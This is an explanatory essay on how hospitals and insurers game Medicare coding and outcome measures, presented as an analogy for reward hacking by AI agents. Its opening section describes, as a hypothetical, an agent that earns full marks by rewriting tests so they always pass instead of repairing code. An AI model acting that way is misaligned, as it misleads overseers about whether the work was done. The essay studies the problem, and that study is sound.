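# Gaming of Health Care Outcome Measures and What It Shows about Reward Hacking by AI Agents

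## What did the payer buy, and what could it see?

Gaming of health care outcome measures means raising a payment or a score by changing what a provider records about its patients, rather than the care it gives them. Medicare, the United States insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays hospitals and private insurers largely according to standard codes for diagnoses, procedures and assessments. Providers write these codes, and those that reach the payer make up the coded record. The payer does not directly observe the true outcome, which is the patient's actual condition or result. Because payment depends largely on the coded record, a provider can sometimes earn more by changing how it describes patients than by improving their care.

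AI developers have a similar problem called reward hacking, in which an AI system scores highly on the signal used to train or test it without doing the intended task. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps with tools such as a code editor, learns partly by making attempts that a grader scores, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader often checks only part of the work. If it runs a set of tests on a program the agent was asked to repair, the agent can earn full marks either by repairing the program or by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. Health care and AI training are worth comparing because in both, the reward depends on a record that the rewarded party helps to produce, and checking that record against what was actually done is expensive. Health care has also had decades of changes in prices, audits and measures, and researchers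 could observe what providers did after them.

Some work already connects the gaming of health care measures with reward hacking. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a hospital in which a patient's true complexity determines the care needed, but the coded complexity determines the payment. The paper treats the resulting distortions as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people act to raise it. The simulated providers follow formulas that the researchers wrote, so the simulation illustrates a mechanism but cannot show how common it is in real hospitals.

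### From the bedside to the bill

A 74-year-old woman might arrive at an American hospital with pneumonia, short of breath and badly underweight. Medicare does not observe her condition. A physician examines her, orders tests and writes notes, and nurses and dietitians add their own. The notes and test results form her chart. After she goes home, a coder working for the hospital turns the chart into codes, and the hospital sends Medicare a claim that contains the codes but not the chart.

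Even the kind of stay is partly the hospital's choice. Instead of admitting a patient, the hospital could keep her for a day or two of "observation" and bill this as an outpatient service. The economist Maggie Shi points out in *Monitoring for Waste*, a study of Medicare audits, that patients often cannot tell the difference and that the hospital's costs are probably similar. Yet in figures from 2015, Medicare paid two to three times as much for an inpatient stay as for observation of patients with the same kinds of diagnosis.

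Coders assign diagnosis codes based on what the physician writes. Under the guidelines in force since October 2026, "the provider's statement that the patient has a particular condition is sufficient" (Centers for Disease Control and Prevention [CDC], 2026), and the coder does not check that statement against clinical criteria. If the physician calls a condition "borderline" at discharge, the coder generally reports it as confirmed. A dietitian may record the woman's body mass index, but the associated diagnosis, malnutrition, has to come from the physician or another practitioner legally accountable for diagnosing her. If the notes conflict, the coder asks that same practitioner. The rule is sensible, since it isn't a coder's job to overrule doctors, but it leaves nobody responsible for questioning the diagnosis before the claim reaches the payer.

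Medicare then assigns the stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of hospital stay with a fixed price. Each group has a weight that reflects the average resources used on its patients, according to *Acute Inpatient PPS* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. The price is a base rate multiplied by that weight. The base rate for operating costs is $6,753 in fiscal year 2026, before adjustments for local wages and other factors, according to *Hospital acute inpatient services payment system* (2025), a guide from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. For fiscal 2027 Medicare raised payments by 2.3 per cent for hospitals that take part in its reporting programmes, according to the National Law Review's *CMS releases FY 2027 IPPS final rule* (2026). The DRG depends on the principal diagnosis, up to 24 secondary diagnoses, up to 25 procedures, and the patient's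 age, sex and discharge status. Medicare can check age and sex in its own files but relies on the claim for most of the rest.

Secondary diagnoses can change the price of a stay substantially. Most of the 346 base groups split into two or three levels of severity, making 772 groups in all. One secondary diagnosis from Medicare's list of major complications is enough to put a stay in the highest level. Suppose that severe malnutrition is on the list, and that the woman's stay has a weight of 1.0 without it and 1.5 with it (the weights are invented). If the physician records that diagnosis, the operating payment rises from $6,753 to about $10,130. The law firm Hall Render, summarising a report by the health department's Inspector General, notes that over half of the stays that hospitals billed at the highest severity reached it on one diagnosis alone. Those diagnoses may be true, since one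 complication can be very expensive to treat, but the payment for much of the most expensive hospital care depends on a single written judgement. Almost 30 per cent of the highest-severity stays were also at least a fifth shorter than the average for their group, which is harder to explain if the patients were very sick.

The hospital keeps the difference between the price and what it spends. Medicare introduced this arrangement in 1983 to encourage thrift, and Shi reports a general view that it has kept hospital spending relatively low. It also makes a higher-priced code almost pure profit if the patient needs no extra care.

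Medicare has to request a patient's chart in order to check it. In 2011, the private contractors it hires to find wrong payments decided 5 per cent of their inpatient audits from claims data alone. For the other 95 per cent, they requested the medical record and had a coder, nurse or other professional read it. These reviewers can catch a code that the chart does not support. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed examples from a trial of these audits, including claims for coagulopathy, a clotting disorder, where the principal diagnosis differed from the one in the medical record. Those claims came to about $2.1 million in improper payments before appeals. A false statement in the chart itself is harder to catch. The auditor can check whether the test results fit the diagnosis, but the hospital chose the tests and wrote up the examination, and the patient has gone home by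 the time of the audit.

### A stay, a level of sickness, or a result

Under the DRG system, Medicare buys a hospital stay of a certain type. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers for each member they cover in place of traditional Medicare. A flat payment would reward insurers for avoiding sick people, so Medicare uses risk adjustment, which changes a payment or a score to account for how sick patients are according to their records.

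The method regresses annual spending on diagnoses and characteristics such as age and sex, using data from people in traditional Medicare. This gives each group of diagnoses a dollar value. Dividing a person's predicted spending by average spending gives a score, with 1.0 as the average. In *Accuracy of Medicare Advantage risk adjustment at the plan level*, a presentation to MedPAC, Johnson (2026) gives the example of a 74-year-old woman. Her age, sex and circumstances add $4,170, diabetes with chronic complications adds $1,753, and vascular disease with complications adds $4,804. The total is $10,727 against an average of $10,558, for a score of 1.016. Without the two diagnoses on record, her score would be 0.395, so they account for about three-fifths of her predicted cost.

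In Johnson's other example, two insurers enrol equally sick members and ask the same price for covering them, but one codes diagnoses more intensively and raises its average score from 1.035 to 1.085. Medicare gives each insurer a share of the gap between its benchmark and its bid, as a rebate to spend on extra benefits. On a benchmark of $1,000, the higher score raises the rebate from $88 to $120. Johnson estimates that the insurer would gain about as much from a quality bonus that raised its benchmark by 5 per cent. The other insurer may have to charge its members a premium to offer the same benefits.

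Paying for results looks like the most direct way to buy an outcome, because the payer names the one it wants. Medicare cuts a hospital's base payments by up to 3 per cent for excess readmissions after treatment for six conditions, including pneumonia and heart failure. It redistributes a further 2 per cent according to measures of outcomes, patient experience, safety and efficiency. The quarter of hospitals with the highest rates of preventable harms, such as falls and catheter infections, generally lose 1 per cent. That penalty continues in fiscal 2027, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *CMS Fiscal Year 2027 Acute Care Hospital and Long-Term Care Hospital* (2026). Highly rated Medicare Advantage plans receive bonuses, which double in certain counties, according to MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage program payment system* (2025).

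Medicare can see some of these results more easily than others. A readmission generates a second claim, so Medicare can learn of it even when the patient goes to a different hospital. The hospital has more control over whether a complication of care is reported, because under the CDC guidelines a coder generally reports one only if the provider's notes support a causal link between the care and the condition. Hospitals therefore have an incentive to document less about complications, whereas DRG prices and risk scores reward documenting more. These incentives can conflict, since a complication that arises during the stay may move the patient into a higher-priced DRG and also count against the hospital's safety score.

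Even when a result is plainly visible, the score also depends on patients' records. In risk adjustment, Medicare compares a hospital's readmissions with the number expected given how sick the records show its patients to be, so recording more diagnoses makes the same number of readmissions look better. Measures also exclude certain patients, often based on a code. If a measure of deaths excluded patients with a code for palliative care, for instance, a hospital could lower its count by adding that code, without preventing any deaths.

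### What can move a recorded result

Suppose a hospital's risk-adjusted death rate for pneumonia falls by a tenth in a year. Care may have improved, with nurses giving antibiotics sooner and more patients surviving. The hospital may have treated different patients because the frailest went elsewhere. Its physicians may have started recording diabetes and kidney disease that they used to leave out. This more complete coding raises payments or scores, but the recorded conditions are real. Or the physicians may have recorded diseases the patients did not have, or more severe forms than the evidence supported. Only this last change, called upcoding or inflated coding, is gaming in the strict sense. It means reporting codes that bring more money or a better score than the patient's condition supports.

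The payer may still lose money through the other routes. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) attributes insurers' higher coding partly to fuller documentation than physicians in traditional Medicare provide and partly to fraudulent data, though it says the available data often cannot separate the causes. Either cause makes Medicare's payments too high, because Medicare set the value of each diagnosis from the sparser records of traditional Medicare. Enrolling healthier members has a similar effect if the risk score misses the difference. A payer can therefore correct its prices based on the total overpayment, but it has to know what was wrong with the patients before it can accuse anyone of inflation.

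*Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how reported codes can mislead. In its model, each insurer reports whatever rate of a diagnosis brings it the most money, after subtracting a cost that grows with the square of the gap between the reported and true rates. One insurer has few scruples and healthy members, 5 per cent of whom have the disease, and it reports 10 per cent. A second has sicker members, 12 per cent of whom have the disease, and cheating costs it three times as much, so it reports about 14 per cent. An auditor who chose the insurer with the highest reported rate would audit the second, although only about an eighth of its diagnoses are false, compared with half of the first's.

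Chang and colleagues prove that a payer cannot use reported rates alone to determine how much an insurer games, though under their assumptions it can rank insurers by comparing what each reports about similar members. Those assumptions are demanding, because the payer needs truthful information about the members from a source other than the disputed code, and an insurer that simply codes more completely than its rivals would be ranked as gaming more.

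### Effort and inflation: an illustration

The economics of incentives gives a reason to expect both real improvement and inflated scores when a measure is rewarded. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In their leading example, tying teachers' pay to test scores may draw effort away from curiosity and writing, which the tests don't measure. They show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when one task can be measured well, if rewarding that task takes effort away from an important task that can't be measured. Their model also covers measures that workers can manipulate, for example by doctoring accounts. They note that if the manipulation wastes resources, the best reward balances that waste against the genuine work the reward motivates.

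*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that contracts generally fall short of the ideal when they reward a measure that differs from the payer's real objective, even if the worker does not mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

A small model, offered purely as an illustration, makes the point concrete. Let *e* be a hospital's real improvement and *s* its inflation. The payer sees only the recorded gain, *e* + *s*, and pays *w* for each recorded point. Improvement costs the hospital c₁e²/2 and inflation costs it c₂s²/2, so each further point of either is dearer than the last. The hospital maximises

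w(e + s) − c₁e²/2 − c₂s²/2.

It increases each activity until the next point costs as much as it earns, so c₁e = w and c₂s = w, which gives e = w/c₁ and s = w/c₂. Inflation's share of the recorded gain is then c₁/(c₁ + c₂), which does not depend on the reward *w*. In the table, c₁ is always 4.

| Case | w | c₂ | Real gain | Inflation | Recorded gain | Inflation's share | Payment per real point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
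| Starting point | 8 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 80% | 40 |
| Reward doubled | 16 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 80% | 80 |
| Inflation made costlier | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% | 16 |

Doubling the reward buys more real improvement, but each real point costs the payer twice as much and the share of inflation stays at 80 per cent. Raising the cost of inflation to 4, through audits and penalties for instance, cuts that share to 50 per cent and leaves real improvement unchanged. The recorded gain drops from 10 to 4, so a payer that watched only the record would think performance had fallen sharply.

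These results depend on the model's assumptions about costs. The first false code costs almost nothing. If every false point also carried a fixed cost of 4, for conscience or fear of prosecution, inflation would be zero at any reward up to 4, then 67 per cent of the recorded gain at a reward of 8 and 75 per cent at 16. A weaker reward would therefore make the record more accurate. The model also treats the costs of care and of false coding as independent, but in a real hospital the same physicians treat patients and write the notes. If the two tasks compete for their time, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a stronger reward for the record can reduce the care patients receive.

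## How much did coding change when codes set the payment?

When Medicare pays more for a diagnosis, hospitals can record it more often, give more care to patients who have it, or do both. These responses are hard to separate in an ordinary year. Medicare resets its prices annually to follow what hospitals charge, so if the price of treating heart failure and the spending on it rise together, the higher spending may have caused the higher price. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny 2003) avoids this problem by studying a price change that did not come from a change in the cost of care.

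### The price change of 1988

In 1987, 40 per cent of DRGs belonged to a pair. Each pair covered one main diagnosis, such as an irregular heartbeat, at two payment rates. Patients went into the higher-paying group if they had a complication or were over 69, and into the lower-paying group otherwise. Medicare's analysts then found that, among patients without complications, hospitals charged only 4 per cent more for those over 69 than for younger ones, while charges were 30 per cent higher when patients had a complication. In 1988 Medicare therefore dropped age from the definitions, so that only a recorded complication put a patient in the higher-paying group.

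Medicare also recalculated the weights. The uncomplicated older patients had left the more expensive groups, so the remaining patients cost more on average, and the weights of those groups rose by 11.3 per cent. The weights of the cheaper groups fell by 6.2 per cent. Together these changes affected 43 per cent of Medicare admissions. The gap between the two weights in a pair widened by 0.20 on average, or about $875 at an urban hospital's 2001 rate, but it widened much more for some diagnoses than for others. A hospital could therefore gain a lot by recording an additional complication in one diagnosis and little in another, although the patients had not changed.

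Dafny used these differences to measure the response of coding. For each pair of groups and each year, the calculation takes the share of patients whom hospitals put in the dearer group and fits

share in dearer group = pair effect + year effect + ψ × (widening of the gap in 1988, counted from 1988 on).

The pair effect absorbs lasting differences between diagnoses, and the year effect absorbs changes common to all of them, such as a general growth in recorded complications. That leaves ψ, which measures how much more the coding of complications rose in diagnoses where the added payment for a complication grew more. Sicker patients are an unlikely explanation for a positive ψ, because illness would have had to worsen most in the diagnoses where Medicare happened to increase that added payment most.

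The average widening of the payment gap raised the share of patients coded into the higher-paying group by 1.5 percentage points among those under 70 and by 2.2 points among older patients. At 2000 spending levels, this cost Medicare about $330 million a year. Dafny's higher figure, $425 million, includes a jump in recorded complications among patients under 70 between 1987 and 1989, part of which may only continue an earlier trend. Both figures probably understate how much coding changed for older patients. Hospitals had been putting all of these patients in the higher-paying groups, so nobody knows how far their share would have fallen if hospitals had coded as before.

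The reform also let Dafny test whether higher prices changed treatment. Medicare had meant to leave total payments unchanged, but errors in its recalculation raised the average price of the paired diagnoses by about 4.6 per cent relative to other diagnoses, before any change in coding. Patients with these diagnoses became more profitable, so hospitals might have offered them better care to attract more of them. Dafny found little sign of this in costs, length of stay, operations, days in intensive care or deaths in hospital. Even an estimate biased upwards implied that hospitals spent only 13 cents of each extra dollar on patients with the diagnosis it was paid for. Hospitals did spend more on planned admissions, where patients have time to compare hospitals, and large and teaching hospitals used more intensive care. Admissions for the better-paid diagnoses did not grow.

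Dafny also found evidence that hospitals spent their extra revenue on care for all admitted patients. Medicare could improve a hospital's care overall by paying it more, but it could not direct better care to patients with a particular diagnosis by raising the price for that diagnosis.

For-profit hospitals responded most. From an overall average of 65 per cent in 1987, the share of patients under 70 with a recorded complication had risen by 1991 by 18 percentage points at for-profit hospitals and by about 13 points at public and non-profit ones. Until 1987 all three types had followed the same trend. But for-profit hospitals were no more sensitive than others to the price gap for a particular diagnosis. They coded more complications across all diagnoses. This fits what a former manager at Columbia/HCA, the largest for-profit chain, said about the company rewarding managers for moving patients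 into the groups with complications. But because the extra rise at for-profit hospitals did not depend on the price gap, anything else that changed at them after 1987 could have contributed to it, and the finding about ownership is less secure than the main result.

Silverman and Skinner found a similar pattern for pneumonia and other respiratory infections. According to Dafny's summary of an early version of their study, hospitals put a rapidly growing share of these patients in the most expensive group between 1989 and 1996 while death rates were falling, which would be surprising if the patients were getting sicker. Non-profit hospitals upcoded more in areas where for-profit hospitals had a larger share of the market. Hospitals in financial trouble upcoded less than financially sound ones, so financial need alone doesn't explain the practice. In the published version (2004), they estimated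 that upcoding rates were 60 per cent higher at for-profit hospitals than at other hospitals.

Both studies call the response upcoding, but claims data alone cannot show that the extra diagnoses were false. Before 1988 a hospital had little reason to record an older patient's complications, because age alone secured the higher price. Afterwards it had good reason to record them, and some of the complications it added were probably real. Expert review of patients' charts gives better evidence. Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990), cited by Dafny, sent a national sample of records to expert coders and attributed a third of the rise in hospitals' average DRG weight between 1986 and 1987 to upcoding, though with a wide margin of error. Psaty and colleagues (1999) reviewed heart failure charts and estimated that upcoding accounted for over a third of the admissions in that group.

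### Birth weights in Germany

Birth weight leaves less room for an innocent explanation, because hospitals record it for every baby and a baby has only one. Germany began to pay for newborn care by DRG in 2003, with prices that jump at eight birth weights between 600 and 2,500 grams. Jürges and Köberlein (2015), in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*, give the average payments for 2010, leaving out cases with surgery. These are the five highest weight classes:

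| Recorded birth weight | Payment if the infant survives | Payment if the infant dies within four days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–1,249 g | €34,075 | €3,037 |
| 1,250–1,499 g | €27,205 | €3,037 |
| 1,500–1,999 g | €13,848 | €3,037 |
| 2,000–2,499 g | €4,080 | €3,037 |
| 2,500 g or more | €1,108 | €3,037 |

A baby of 1,510 grams costs about as much to treat as one of 1,490 grams, but the hospital receives over €13,000 more for the lighter one. An auditor has almost no chance of catching a small change to the recorded weight, because newborns lose about a tenth of their weight in the first few days. A doctor or midwife puts the false number in the chart at the start, before any coder sees it, so even an auditor who requests the full record will find that it supports the claim.

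Jürges and Köberlein examined the recorded weights of about 10 million babies born between 1996 and 2010. True birth weights should form a smooth curve, with about as many babies just above a given weight as just below it. Staff often round to the nearest 50 or 100 grams, so the researchers first corrected for this. Before the new prices, the curve was fairly smooth, apart from small surpluses just under 1,000 and 1,500 grams. From 2003, hospitals recorded fewer babies than expected just above the payment thresholds and more than expected just below them, with no similar pattern at weights that did not affect payment.

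By this estimate, hospitals moved at least 12,000 babies into a lower weight class between 2003 and 2010 and gained nearly €115 million, or roughly €9,600 per baby. The number of babies equals about 3 per cent of all German births under 2,500 grams in those years. Staff shifted weights more often where the price jump was larger, and where the hospital went on to treat the baby itself and so kept the extra money.

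Staff tended not to change the weights of infants who were unlikely to survive, which makes financial sense because the hospital receives the same €3,037 for any baby who dies within four days. Among babies of the same weight, staff were more likely to record a lower weight for those who would probably need longer and costlier treatment, such as those born earlier in pregnancy. This is harder to explain by money, because the false weight brings in the same extra payment for either baby and the hospital bears the cost of treatment whatever weight it records. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that doctors and midwives find it easier to cheat when the payment for the true weight would not cover the baby's care, because they can then see the false entry as correcting an unfair price.

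Japan's payment system has a weaker version of the same incentive. It pays for newborn intensive care by the day but caps the number of days according to birth weight. Jürges and Köberlein report that Shigeoka and Fushimi (2014) found manipulated weights at the cut-offs of 1,000 and 1,500 grams. The birth-weight studies are the clearest evidence that clinicians themselves will falsify a record for money. They are weaker evidence of how common this is elsewhere, because few diagnoses offer such a large gain for a small lie that is so unlikely to be detected.

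### False codes or missing ones?

For most diagnoses, a rise in coding could mean that hospitals added false codes or that they stopped leaving out true ones. Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2019), in *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, call these explanations "bill inflation" and "costly coding". Under the second, hospitals leave out real conditions because documenting them takes more time and effort than the extra payment is worth. In simplified form, their model says that

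share of patients coded high = (1 − α) × I + α × C,

where α is the share of patients who truly qualify for the higher-priced code, I is the share of unqualified patients whom the hospital codes high anyway, and C is the share of qualified patients whom it codes high. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients qualify, and that it codes 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest at the higher price. Half of all its patients then carry the higher code. If the price gap widens and the figure rises to 55 per cent, the hospital may have found every real complication it used to miss (C rises to 100 per cent), or it may have doubled its false ones (I rises to 20 per cent). The claims look the same. Dafny's ψ is positive in both cases.

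To separate the explanations, Gowrisankaran and colleagues used electronic medical records, which change how much work documentation takes. These systems copy old diagnoses into new notes and prompt physicians for the details that justify a code. Those details became more important in late 2007, when Medicare tightened its list of complications. A chronic disease had often been enough to raise the price of a stay, but now the hospital generally had to document a new acute illness or an acute phase of the chronic one. Under the old list, 77.7 per cent of 2006 admissions had a qualifying complication; under the new list, only 40.3 per cent would have had one.

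The researchers used all Medicare inpatient claims from 2005 to 2009 to compare hospitals that had electronic records before 2007 with hospitals that still had none at the end of 2009. After the reform, the share of patients with the highest-priced code rose by 1.64 percentage points more at the hospitals with electronic records. This fits the idea that documentation takes work and that the software reduces that work. But software that copies diagnoses from one note to the next could also make false codes easier to enter.

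The most informative test concerned codes that reduce a hospital's payment. From late 2008 Medicare penalised hospitals for certain preventable harms acquired during the stay, such as a urinary infection from a catheter. Hospitals had to state for each diagnosis whether it was present on admission. Once the penalty began, hospitals with electronic records reported relatively more of these harms as acquired during the stay, mainly because they filled in the admission field more thoroughly. This lowered their own payments. Bill inflation cannot explain that result, because a hospital using its software to inflate bills would have reported the harms as present on admission.

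A comparison of medical and surgical patients supports the same conclusion. Surgeons use electronic records less than other physicians do, and the complications that raise a price are all medical conditions. After the reform, the share of top codes at hospitals with electronic records, relative to other hospitals, rose by 2.21 percentage points among medical patients and fell by 2.03 points among surgical patients. The price gap also seemed to lose its influence on coding. Before the reform, a gap wider by one unit of DRG weight was associated with a share of top codes 0.6 percentage points higher, and afterwards it had no significant effect. Dafny's estimates imply that a change of that size would have raised the share by 7 to 11 points in 1988.

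Gowrisankaran and colleagues conclude that the cost of coding was the main influence on how hospitals coded after 2007. They calculate that Medicare would pay $1.04 billion more a year if every hospital coded like the early adopters of electronic records, which is under 1 per cent of what it spent on admissions in 2018. They have good evidence that hospitals had been leaving out real conditions, but weaker evidence that inflation had become rare, because comparing hospitals with and without electronic records cancels out any inflation that both groups practised equally. The penalised harms also occurred in only about 0.3 per cent of discharges, so a hospital could report them honestly, lose little money, and still inflate its ordinary bills.

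Stricter enforcement may also have made inflating diagnoses less attractive over time. A medical resident told Dafny that coding staff had asked the resident to change a diagnosis of urinary tract infection to septicaemia, a far more serious condition, because the hospital needed the money. Gowrisankaran and colleagues, who repeated the story in 2019, wrote that Medicare had since demanded much stricter documentation, so a coder had to support septicaemia with specific criteria or risk penalties and a reversal in an audit.

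*Upcoding Linked to Up to Two-Thirds of Growth in Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges in 5 States* (Crespin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that upcoding continued. Between 2011 and 2019, the number of discharges that hospitals in those states coded at the highest intensity grew by 41 per cent. The researchers expected growth of 13 per cent from the changes they could observe in patients and hospitals. They link the difference, about two-thirds of the total growth, to upcoding.

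Their method counts any growth that the observed changes do not explain as possible upcoding, so it cannot rule out causes missing from the data. Patients may have become sicker in ways that discharge data miss, for instance because hospitals moved milder cases to outpatient care and admitted only the worst. More complete coding is also a likely cause. Most American hospitals adopted electronic records around this period, encouraged by a 2009 law, and in October 2015 the country switched to a new set of diagnosis codes. If electronic records help hospitals document real conditions, as Gowrisankaran and colleagues found, then part of the unexplained growth is probably real illness that hospitals used to leave out. Two-thirds is best read as an upper limit on the share due to upcoding, as the paper's title also presents it.

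### Private insurers

In Medicare Advantage, a diagnosis raises the payment for a whole year of coverage. Comparing its risk scores with those of traditional Medicare would not measure the effect on coding, because different people choose the two programmes. Medicare Advantage members may have higher scores because they are sicker, or equal scores because they are healthier but coded more heavily.

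In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) dealt with this by averaging scores across everyone on Medicare in a county. In a county of 1,000 such people whose scores would average 1.00 if traditional Medicare covered them all, 100 healthy residents with an average score of 0.80 might move to a private plan. The average in traditional Medicare would rise to 1.02, although nobody had become sicker. If both programmes coded alike, the county average would stay at 1.00, because the same people would still live there. If the insurer's coding added 10 per cent to its members' scores, the county average would rise to 1.008. A rise in the county average as private enrolment grows therefore measures the difference in coding, regardless of who moved. The method requires that the county's true health does not change for other reasons at the same time.

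Private plans' members had risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher by this method than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The difference was larger where insurers and physicians had closer ties, and largest where they were fully integrated. Insurers need physicians to record diagnoses, but an independent physician who is paid a fee for each service gains little from recording more of them. An insurer can give physicians a reason to record more by owning their practice or passing on part of its payment.

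The comparison is with traditional Medicare, which has sparser coding because diagnoses made outside hospitals have little effect on what it pays. The 6 to 16 per cent therefore includes real diseases, which Geruso and Layton's design cannot separate from false ones. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) covers 697 contracts from 193 insurers. According to *Medicare Advantage coding differences drove $33B in extra payments*, an article in the trade publication Becker's, the study measured how often diagnoses stayed on a member's record from one year to the next and how often new ones appeared, and it estimated the extra payments at $33 billion in 2021. A diagnosis can stay on the record legitimately. Diabetes, for example, rarely goes away, so a record that drops it after a year is usually wrong.

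In the most prominent official estimate, published in March 2026, MedPAC projects that Medicare will pay insurers $76 billion (14 per cent) more in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Coding accounts for $22 billion of this and the enrolment of people who cost less than their risk scores predict accounts for $57 billion, while other factors subtract about $3 billion. MedPAC estimates that the risk scores of insurers' members were about 14 per cent higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare in 2024, and that the gap will fall to about 10 per cent in 2026, mainly because of a new payment formula. The law requires Medicare to cut the scores by at least 5.9 per cent to allow for heavier coding, and Medicare has never cut them by more than the minimum. After that cut, the scores will still be about 4 per cent higher in 2026.

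Insurers dispute these figures. *MedPAC*, a memo by Buck (2026) for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by officials at Medicare's own agency that puts the effect of coding at only 1.5 to 2 per cent. But *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) explains that the officials applied the new formula to diagnoses from 2022, before insurers could adapt to it. Insurers may since have shifted their effort to diagnoses that still pay, so the analysis probably overstates what the formula achieves in practice.

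The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) points out that the officials used MedPAC's method, and that MedPAC's 4 per cent includes growth in coding after 2022. On this reading, the two figures are broadly consistent. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office also estimates about 4 per cent after the statutory cut.

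| Estimate | Period | How much coding raises scores or payments |
|---|---|---|
| MedPAC, before the statutory cut | 2024 | about 14% |
| MedPAC, before the statutory cut | 2026 (projected) | about 10% |
| MedPAC, after the cut | 2026 (projected) | about 4% |
| Medicare officials, after the cut, as Adler and colleagues report | 2022 diagnoses under the new formula | 1.5–2 points |
| Congressional Budget Office, after the cut, as the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget reports | 2026 to 2036 (projected) | about 4% |

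A more serious objection is that MedPAC and the officials both attribute insurers' higher scores to coding rather than to worse health, once they have adjusted for demographic differences such as age and sex. MedPAC (2026) acknowledges this about its own method in a June research presentation. If people in private plans are sicker than others of the same age and sex, the method counts illness as coding. If they are healthier, it understates the coding, because insurers must have added even more diagnoses to reach the scores they report.

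The evidence leans towards the second possibility. The Congressional Budget Office notes that many studies find Medicare Advantage members to be healthier, according to *Medicare Advantage enrollment share to reach 57% by 2036*, in Becker's. A study by the data company Inovalon, supported by the insurers' association AHIP, reached the opposite conclusion. It followed 10,287 people who joined a private plan within three months of turning 65 and compared them with similar people in traditional Medicare. Researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center object that such recent retirees do not represent the 35.5 million people in private plans. These researchers are not neutral either, since one of them is a former vice chair of MedPAC and the industry has attacked their research on the subject.

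The estimates are still disputed. MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended them at a Better Medicare Alliance event in September 2026 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*). The figure for the enrolment of cheaper members is also unsettled, and *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, which uses insurers' own records of care, gives a different one.

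Insurers vary widely around the average. According to MedPAC, eight organisations coded at least 20 per cent more intensively than traditional Medicare in 2024, and eight of the ten largest exceeded the statutory cut of 5.9 per cent by at least five percentage points. But 16 per cent of members were in plans that coded too lightly to make up for the cut. Medicare reduces every plan's scores by the same percentage, so these plans lose money because of a practice they took little part in, while the heaviest coders keep most of what they gained.

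## When results were rewarded or penalised, did care improve or only the record?

When Medicare paid more for sicker patients, hospitals and insurers recorded more sickness. Payers have also targeted results directly, by penalising readmissions and infections or by publishing how often nursing homes sedate their residents and how long hospitals keep patients waiting. To tell whether a recorded improvement is real, researchers need evidence that comes from someone other than the providers or that the incentive could not have influenced. They have found such evidence for four programmes, though its quality varies.

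| Programme | Result that counted | What the provider recorded | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US readmission penalties, from 2012 | Readmissions within 30 days, relative to the number expected | The diagnoses that set the expected number | Raw rates, rates recalculated with fewer codes, hospitals outside the programme |
| US infection penalties, from 2008 | Infections that began in hospital | Whether each infection was present on admission | States with stricter reporting rules, chart reviews |
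| US nursing-home ratings, from 2015 | Share of long-stay residents given antipsychotic drugs | The drugs, and the diagnoses that exempt a resident | Drug and medical claims, inspections |
| English waiting-time targets, from 2001 | Waits longer than a set maximum | Waiting lists and treatment times | Audits, patient surveys, comparison with Scotland |

### Readmission penalties

Congress created the readmission penalties in March 2010, and Medicare began to apply them in October 2012, at first for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Risk-adjusted readmissions fell fastest between those two dates. Several studies credited the programme, since hospitals had reason to improve before the penalties began. But *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) traced about half of the extra decline to a change in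 the claim form.

Medicare bases the expected number of readmissions on patients' age, sex and earlier diagnoses. Ody and colleagues calculated the adjusted rate for each month as

adjusted rate = average rate over the whole period × (actual rate ÷ predicted rate).

Suppose that the average rate is 20 per cent, and that hospitals readmit 20 per cent of patients every month. If the predicted rate is also 20 per cent, the adjusted rate is 20 per cent too. If claims then begin to list more diagnoses for the same patients, and the predicted rate rises to 21 per cent, the adjusted rate drops to 19 per cent even though hospitals are readmitting just as many people.

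Until 2011, the standard electronic claim had room for nine diagnoses, plus a tenth code for the cause of an injury. In January 2011, most hospitals switched to a new version with room for 25. In November 2010, 81 per cent of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later, only 15 per cent did, and 70 per cent listed eleven or more. The share with eight or fewer barely changed, which suggests that hospitals had been running out of space on the old form.

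To remove the effect of the new form, Ody and colleagues recalculated every patient's risk using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim, for claims from both before and after the switch. The first nine may not match exactly what hospitals would have reported on the old form, but they are a reasonable substitute because hospitals had always tended to list the diagnoses that mattered most for the risk score near the top. The calculation covered about 7 million admissions at 3,350 hospitals.

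| Period | Yearly change in readmission rate, all codes | Yearly change, first nine codes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 to March 2010, before the law | −0.18 points | −0.17 points |
| April 2010 to September 2012, before the penalties | −1.22 points | −0.71 points |
| October 2012 to November 2014, with penalties | −0.44 points | −0.56 points |

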